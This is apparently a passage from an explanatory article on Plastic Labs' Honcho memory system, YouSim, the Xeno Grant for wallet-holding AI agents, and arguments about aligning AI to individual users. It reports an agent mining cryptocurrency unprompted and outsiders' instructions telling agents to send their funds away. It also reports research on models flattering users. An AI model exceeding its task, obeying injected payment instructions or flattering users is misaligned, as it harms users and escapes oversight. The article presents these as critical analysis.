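Leer's own work is hard to separate from the company's. The documented parts involve ideas and explaining them more than engineering: the name, the proposals on Discord for checking whether a representation is faithful, and the interviews. In November 2026 Plastic Labs invited large customers to "Contact Founders", so the founders probably still deal with some customers themselves, but the company did not say which founder does what.

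The company now sells Honcho at $2 per million tokens stored, with unlimited basic retrieval, and publishes the code for anyone who wants to run it themselves. It advertises Honcho for AI companions, coding agents, games, education, customer support and office work, and promises savings of 60 to 90 percent on tokens. A heavy user quoted on the same page reports sending the model 10 to 15 percent less text, which may be closer to what some customers should expect.

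Better evidence of adoption comes from outside the company. Nous Research's *Honcho Memory* describes Honcho as an add-on for Hermes Agent, Nous Research's AI agent. Hermes keeps its ordinary memory in text files that it edits, while Honcho automatically builds a profile of the user after each conversation. Earlier releases of Hermes included Honcho. Users now install it from a catalogue, and Plastic Labs maintains the add-on.

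Plastic Labs also does research less directly linked to its product. In March 2026 it announced that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted three papers with authors from the company, two of them for workshops. The third, SPIRAL, trained a small language model by having it play simple games against itself. Playing a simplified form of poker improved the model's results on mathematics benchmarks by 8.6 percent. Plastic Labs hoped to teach models to understand people by moving on to games such as Mafia, in which players must work out who is lying, but the published experiments tested only reasoning and mathematics.

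In July 2026 Plastic Labs described four common ways of using Honcho, one of which comes close to Vinge's Local Honcho. A person connects a chat assistant, a coding agent, an autonomous agent and an import of emails and notes to a single store, and something mentioned to one of them becomes available to the rest. The user has to set this up, because the add-ons keep a separate store for each tool by default. In January 2026 the company still described sharing between different companies' applications as something for the future.

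Another of the four is a tutor that takes pupils through historical simulations. Pupils interact with a mentor and other characters, but only the mentor explains things. Honcho tracks what each pupil has understood over many sessions, so teachers can see which misconceptions recur. Bloom kept no such long-term record. Plastic Labs did not name a school that uses the new tutor or publish any results from its pupils.

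## Agent identity and AI aligned to the individual

Plastic Labs says that Honcho models identity, which the company defined in a September 2025 note as a body of information that persists as one thing while its contents change. This is an unusual use of the word, and it means that a person, an AI agent, a brand and an internet meme all have identities. The company started from the practical problem that the quality of an AI system's answer depends on the information it receives, some of which stays the same for years while the rest keeps changing.

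The note's two named influences are the philosophers Derek Parfit and David Lewis, who both asked what makes someone the same person at eight and at eighty. Lewis thought of a person as a series of short-lived stages joined by psychological links, such as memories and intentions. Parfit argued that these links matter more in survival than whether the later person is strictly "the same". Their approach suits a software company because a program can store a record of memories and intentions. In an earlier post, Plastic Labs wrote that each person has several identities at once, since people behave differently at work, with family or when angry.

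### YouSim and its unofficial token

In June 2024, the company released YouSim, a game that simulates any character the player names, such as Socrates, a friend or an alien. The player types into an imitation of an old-fashioned computer terminal, and an instance of Anthropic's Claude plays the character. The player can invent commands to change the character, and a second instance of Claude can take over directing the simulation if the player runs out of ideas.

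YouSim was meant to show that a language model already contains every possible identity. Leer had made the same claim on X twelve days earlier, which is the clearest link between him and the game. A model can write a speech for any name it is given, but that does not show that the speech resembles the person. Only people who know the person can check the resemblance, which is possible for a simulated friend but not for a simulated Socrates.

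Plastic Labs tried to measure this kind of imitation in December 2024. GPT-4o wrote statements that each of 100 personality types would accept or reject. The types came from five systems, including Myers-Briggs, star signs and tarot cards. Other models were given a few of each type's answers and predicted the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 94.6 percent, which means its imitation of a type usually fitted that type's answers better than those of nearly all the others. The company said it used these systems to get a wide range of characters and was not endorsing astrology. Because GPT-4o wrote the correct answers, the test mainly shows that language models share the same stereotypes of types such as Leo, and does not show that they can imitate a real person.

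In early November 2024, an anonymous person launched $YOUSIM, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly because others are talking about it) inspired by the game. Plastic Labs had welcomed the attention, but stated on 11 November that it had not issued the token and did not control it, and that its products would remain separate. On 8 November, the company had brought YouSim to X, where anyone could start a simulation or branch off from someone else's. It credited Voruganti and a colleague, Ben, with that work.

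Supporters of the token gave some of it to the company's grants programme, which had received about 7.6 percent of the total supply by mid-December. Plastic Labs then said it would develop YouSim into a larger platform and spend part of the revenue on buying and destroying tokens, which tends to raise the price of those that remain, including those held by the grants programme. The company had quickly moved away from keeping the token separate from its products, although in November it had left open the possibility of linking them later.

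### Xeno Grant

Plastic Labs used the donated tokens to help fund its next experiment, Xeno Grant, which it announced with Betaworks and the Solana Foundation on 18 December 2024. The foundation supports the cryptocurrency network on which $YOUSIM runs. Each of the three organisations offered $5,000 per agent. Plastic Labs would pay in $YOUSIM, Betaworks in a dollar-backed cryptocurrency and the foundation in Solana's own currency. They promised to pay the agents themselves rather than their developers. The agents would also attend a four-week programme modelled on investors' programmes for start-up founders.

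Applicants had to meet three criteria:

- **Identity:** the agent controls and manages its own inputs.
- **Custody:** the agent holds its own cryptocurrency wallet, can receive assets and makes transactions autonomously.
- **Novelty:** the agent has some other new autonomous ability, and commits to a significant open-source contribution by the end of the programme.

"Identity" here means control, whereas in the 2025 note it means persistence through change. Honcho's representation of a user has identity only in the second sense, because it persists as it changes but doesn't control anything.

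Each of the three participating agents received $15,000, according to the event page for the Xeno Grant Demo Day at Betaworks in New York. Under the original terms, the last of three payments was held back until after that day, so the figure probably includes money not yet paid. The agents are not named on the page or in Plastic Labs' later posts about agents and payments, so readers cannot tell what they did with the money or whether their developers could override their control of their wallets.

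Leer's role is also unclear. The announcement has no byline, and no source credits him with the idea or with choosing the winners. In March 2025 he discussed the subject with Middle Tech, whose notes mention a recent experiment, probably Xeno Grant, in which a simulated identity received a grant and held its own wallet.

### Does an agent need its own identity and money?

The company defended the programme with an argument that has four steps:

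1. Agency requires control over one's own inputs.
2. Present AI agents do not have that control.
3. To gain agency, they must therefore help to form their own identity.
4. They must also be able to hold property and make payments, because an identity needs some way to act on the world.

In support of step 1, Plastic Labs asked readers to imagine a person whose every input someone else chooses. This person has also been brainwashed into obedience, has no lasting memory and may work only on other people's tasks. Nobody would call such a person free, but the example combines four conditions, and the brainwashing may be the main reason the person seems unfree. Children do not choose their parents, first language or school, and most still grow up to run their own lives. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought freedom lay instead in the ability to reflect on one's desires and to want some of them,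 and not others, to guide one's actions. An agent could choose everything it reads and still lack that ability.

The argument also relies on two meanings of "agency", the ability to get things done and self-government. A program that books a trip on someone's instructions has only the first. If the aim is only to build useful agents, control over inputs may be unnecessary.

Step 2 was a fair description of most agents in 2024, but an agent can have partial control over its inputs. An agent that searches the web chooses some of what it reads, and Nous Research's Hermes Agent edits its own memory files. Developers still write the standing instructions and run the machines. Plastic Labs did not say how much control an applicant needed.

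The company's best illustration of step 3 came in February 2025, when it rebuilt Bloom on Hermes 3, a language model from Nous Research. Hermes 3 tends to express uncertainty when asked who it is, which the company saw as a blank canvas. The team wrote one side of a conversation and kept the model's replies almost unedited. Hermes first said that it did not know who or where it was. The team told it that it was a tutor called Bloom, that schools were failing their pupils, and that students had asked for it every day since it went away. Its replies grew more enthusiastic, and it then accepted its formal instructions. The company used this conversation to open every session with a pupil.

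Plastic Labs called the process collaborative, but the team supplied the name, history and purpose, and the model agreed to all of them. The company had complained that language models "yearn to assist", so the model's agreement is weak evidence that it helped decide anything. The method may still be a good way to write instructions, since the team could check at each turn whether the model had understood.

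Step 4 is the weakest, because an agent can spend money without owning it, as an employee does with a company card. The Cognitive Revolution's *402 Payment Required*, a podcast episode about a payment system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes agents with modest budgets for buying information or hiring help. Plastic Labs later used that system in two products that let agents spend money without having to own any. In Penny for Your Thoughts, released in August 2025, an AI interviews a person about something they know well, and other people or their agents pay to ask questions about it. In Honcho Chat, an assistant released that November, users put money in a wallet they share with their agents and tell the agents what to buy.

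Real ownership would also raise a problem that Parfit discussed at length. He imagined one person dividing into two, each with equally strong psychological links to the original. Plastic Labs has suggested that agents might one day copy themselves to gain more varied experience. If an agent with a wallet did so, both copies would have the key and an equal claim to the money.

### The case for individual alignment

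An agent with its own identity may have goals that differ from its user's. In the rest of its work, by contrast, Plastic Labs aims to build AI so closely aligned with its user that it acts as an extension of that person. The company pursues both agent identity and this kind of alignment, which can coexist in different products, but a single agent cannot achieve both when its goals conflict with its user's.

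In the 2025 post that launched its hosted service, Plastic Labs argued that most AI products suit an average user because they follow standards their users had no part in setting. It compared this to a notebook that refuses to store certain memories, or a word processor that disapproves of its owner's ideas. It also argued that a tool someone depends on becomes part of their identity, so each user should decide how their AI is aligned and own the data that makes this possible.

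Leer and his co-authors had presented a version of this in their 2023 paper, which ended by suggesting that AI systems might become "more appendage than agent". They cited a 1998 article in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that when Otto looks up the address of a museum, the notebook does what memory does for other people, so it counts as part of his mind.

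Otto's notebook is more like Honcho's stored notes than like an agent. But Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote what is in it, while Honcho contains a model's guesses about its user, which the user may never have seen. An agent's actions also affect other people. Even if it were part of its user, the user could not do whatever they liked with it, just as people are not free to do whatever they like with their own hands. Depending on an agent doesn't give users a right to dictate its standards either, since patients depend on their doctors without having that right.

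In the Middle Tech interview, Leer takes a more practical view of alignment, treating it as a user-experience problem. He would fix a badly aligned system by building a product that understands its user better. This is a sensible way to think about an assistant that writes in the wrong tone or explains what its user already knows, but it is less helpful when the system harms someone other than the user.

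The company also prefers to keep the rules out of the language model itself. It has approvingly quoted Nous Research's view that a model should follow instructions neutrally and that safety measures belong in the systems developers build around it. This would move decisions away from the large AI companies, but not necessarily to users, since each application's developer would set its limits.

### The shared network

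Since 2025, the company has promised a network that would give users more control. Each person would own one Honcho representation and carry it between applications. The company hopes that combining information from many settings will make the representation increasingly faithful, and it expects markets to develop around it.

Other investors in the field share the ambition. Weinberg and Hawes, of the investment firm ex/ante, warn in a post written with Union Square Ventures that a few AI companies could collect people's memories in closed systems and use them to dominate the market. They want people to be able to move their data freely, and systems designed to make misuse impossible, because they do not think a company's promise is enough. They think open systems are more practical now that language models can translate between data formats and capable models can run on people's own devices.

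The network was still a plan in March 2026, when Plastic Labs said that Honcho would "soon" be a shared layer. Honcho Chat is a step towards it, since paying subscribers can import their ChatGPT history. The network is in some tension with the company's slogan of decentralising alignment. In 2024 the company listed "re-centralizing user identity with Honcho" among the security benefits of its design, because applications would have less reason to build their own profiles. One well-guarded store may be safer than a dozen poorly guarded ones, but a single breach would expose everything. Developers can run Honcho's open code themselves, which reduces their dependence on the company but does not stop an application from keeping a copy of data it has already received.

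### Harm, flattery, privacy and money

The most obvious objection is that some users want to hurt people. A system that adopts a fraudster's goals becomes a better tool for fraud, however well it understands the fraudster. A natural reply is to set common limits and let users decide everything within them, as Plastic Labs does in practice. In 2025, it instructed its tutor, Bloom, to avoid promoting harmful activities and to ask for clarification when a request could be harmful or innocent. Since the company accepts some rules that pupils didn't choose, its dispute with the large AI companies is about how many common rules there should be and who should write them.

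Flattery is harder to deal with because it can look like success. In 2025, Plastic Labs blamed it on products that treat everyone alike, complaining that "we all get the same generic, sycophantic outputs". But research suggests that personal information can make it worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues gave models two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The models tended to agree with users more when given this context, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. The researchers did not test Honcho, but it is designed to produce such profiles.

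Users may not object to a model that flatters them. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers more highly. This is a problem for Leer's approach, because a company that judges alignment by user experience would count those conversations as good. A defender could reply that a system with a deep understanding of its user would detect when that person needs to hear an objection. That may be true, but the developer would have to test for it separately, because flattery raises satisfaction scores.

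In 2023, Leer and his co-authors proposed addressing the privacy risk with encryption, rules about which application may see what, and special hardware that keeps data hidden from the rest of the computer while a program uses it. They noted that data sent to an outside model such as GPT-4 would be harder to protect. When Plastic Labs launched Honcho Chat two years later, it still listed encryption and users' custody of their data among its future experiments.

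Consent is another difficulty. In December 2025 Plastic Labs gave the example of a matchmaking service that uses Honcho to infer how its users live and what they like from email inboxes they volunteer. Those inboxes also contain messages from friends, relatives and former partners who have not agreed to this.

When agents handle money, it is harder to say who is responsible if something goes wrong. The investment firm a16z, which is enthusiastic about payments by agents, concedes that responsibility is unclear when an agent is party to a transaction. The risk goes beyond bad purchases. Fortune (2026) noted that a research team affiliated with Alibaba had reported its agent mining cryptocurrency unprompted. Outsiders may also persuade an agent to send them its funds. When Coinbase released a tool for giving any agent a wallet, White wrote a joke instruction in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm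 at risk of running out of material* telling such agents to send her everything they had.

Developers can limit the damage with spending caps and human approval for large payments. Those controls work because a person remains in charge, and Xeno Grant was meant to move away from that. The programme did not require developers to form a company, so someone harmed by one of its agents might have had trouble finding anyone to sue.

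### The pupil who only wants the answer

If users decide how their AI is aligned, an AI tutor should write a pupil's essay when the pupil asks. Bloom's 2025 instructions suggest the same. They describe Bloom as an expert in Socratic dialogue, which is teaching by asking questions, but they also tell it to help users "in any way they request" and to answer every question. The only teaching they require is one relevant question at the end of each reply.

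That answer would probably leave the pupil worse off later. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school pupils in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. One behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints that teachers had helped to design. Both groups did much better in practice than pupils who had no AI. In a later exam without AI, the group that had used the ordinary version scored 17 percent lower than the pupils who had practised without AI, while the group that had received hints scored about the same as those pupils.

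Plastic Labs could answer that individual alignment means serving the pupil's deeper goals, which Honcho is supposed to infer. If this pupil wants to become a lawyer, the tutor should refuse to write the essay and help with the argument instead. But then the AI is overruling a clear request because of its guess about what the user really wants, and the company called a word processor paternalistic for interfering less than that.

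Asking the pupil in advance would be better. On a calm day, a pupil might choose a rule that the tutor gives no answers until the pupil has tried twice, and the tutor could enforce it the night before a deadline. The pupil would still be in charge, and the tutor would not have to guess. This works only for pupils who want to learn at least some of the time. For a twelve-year-old who never wants to, a parent or teacher has to set the rule, and the tutor is then aligned to someone other than its user.
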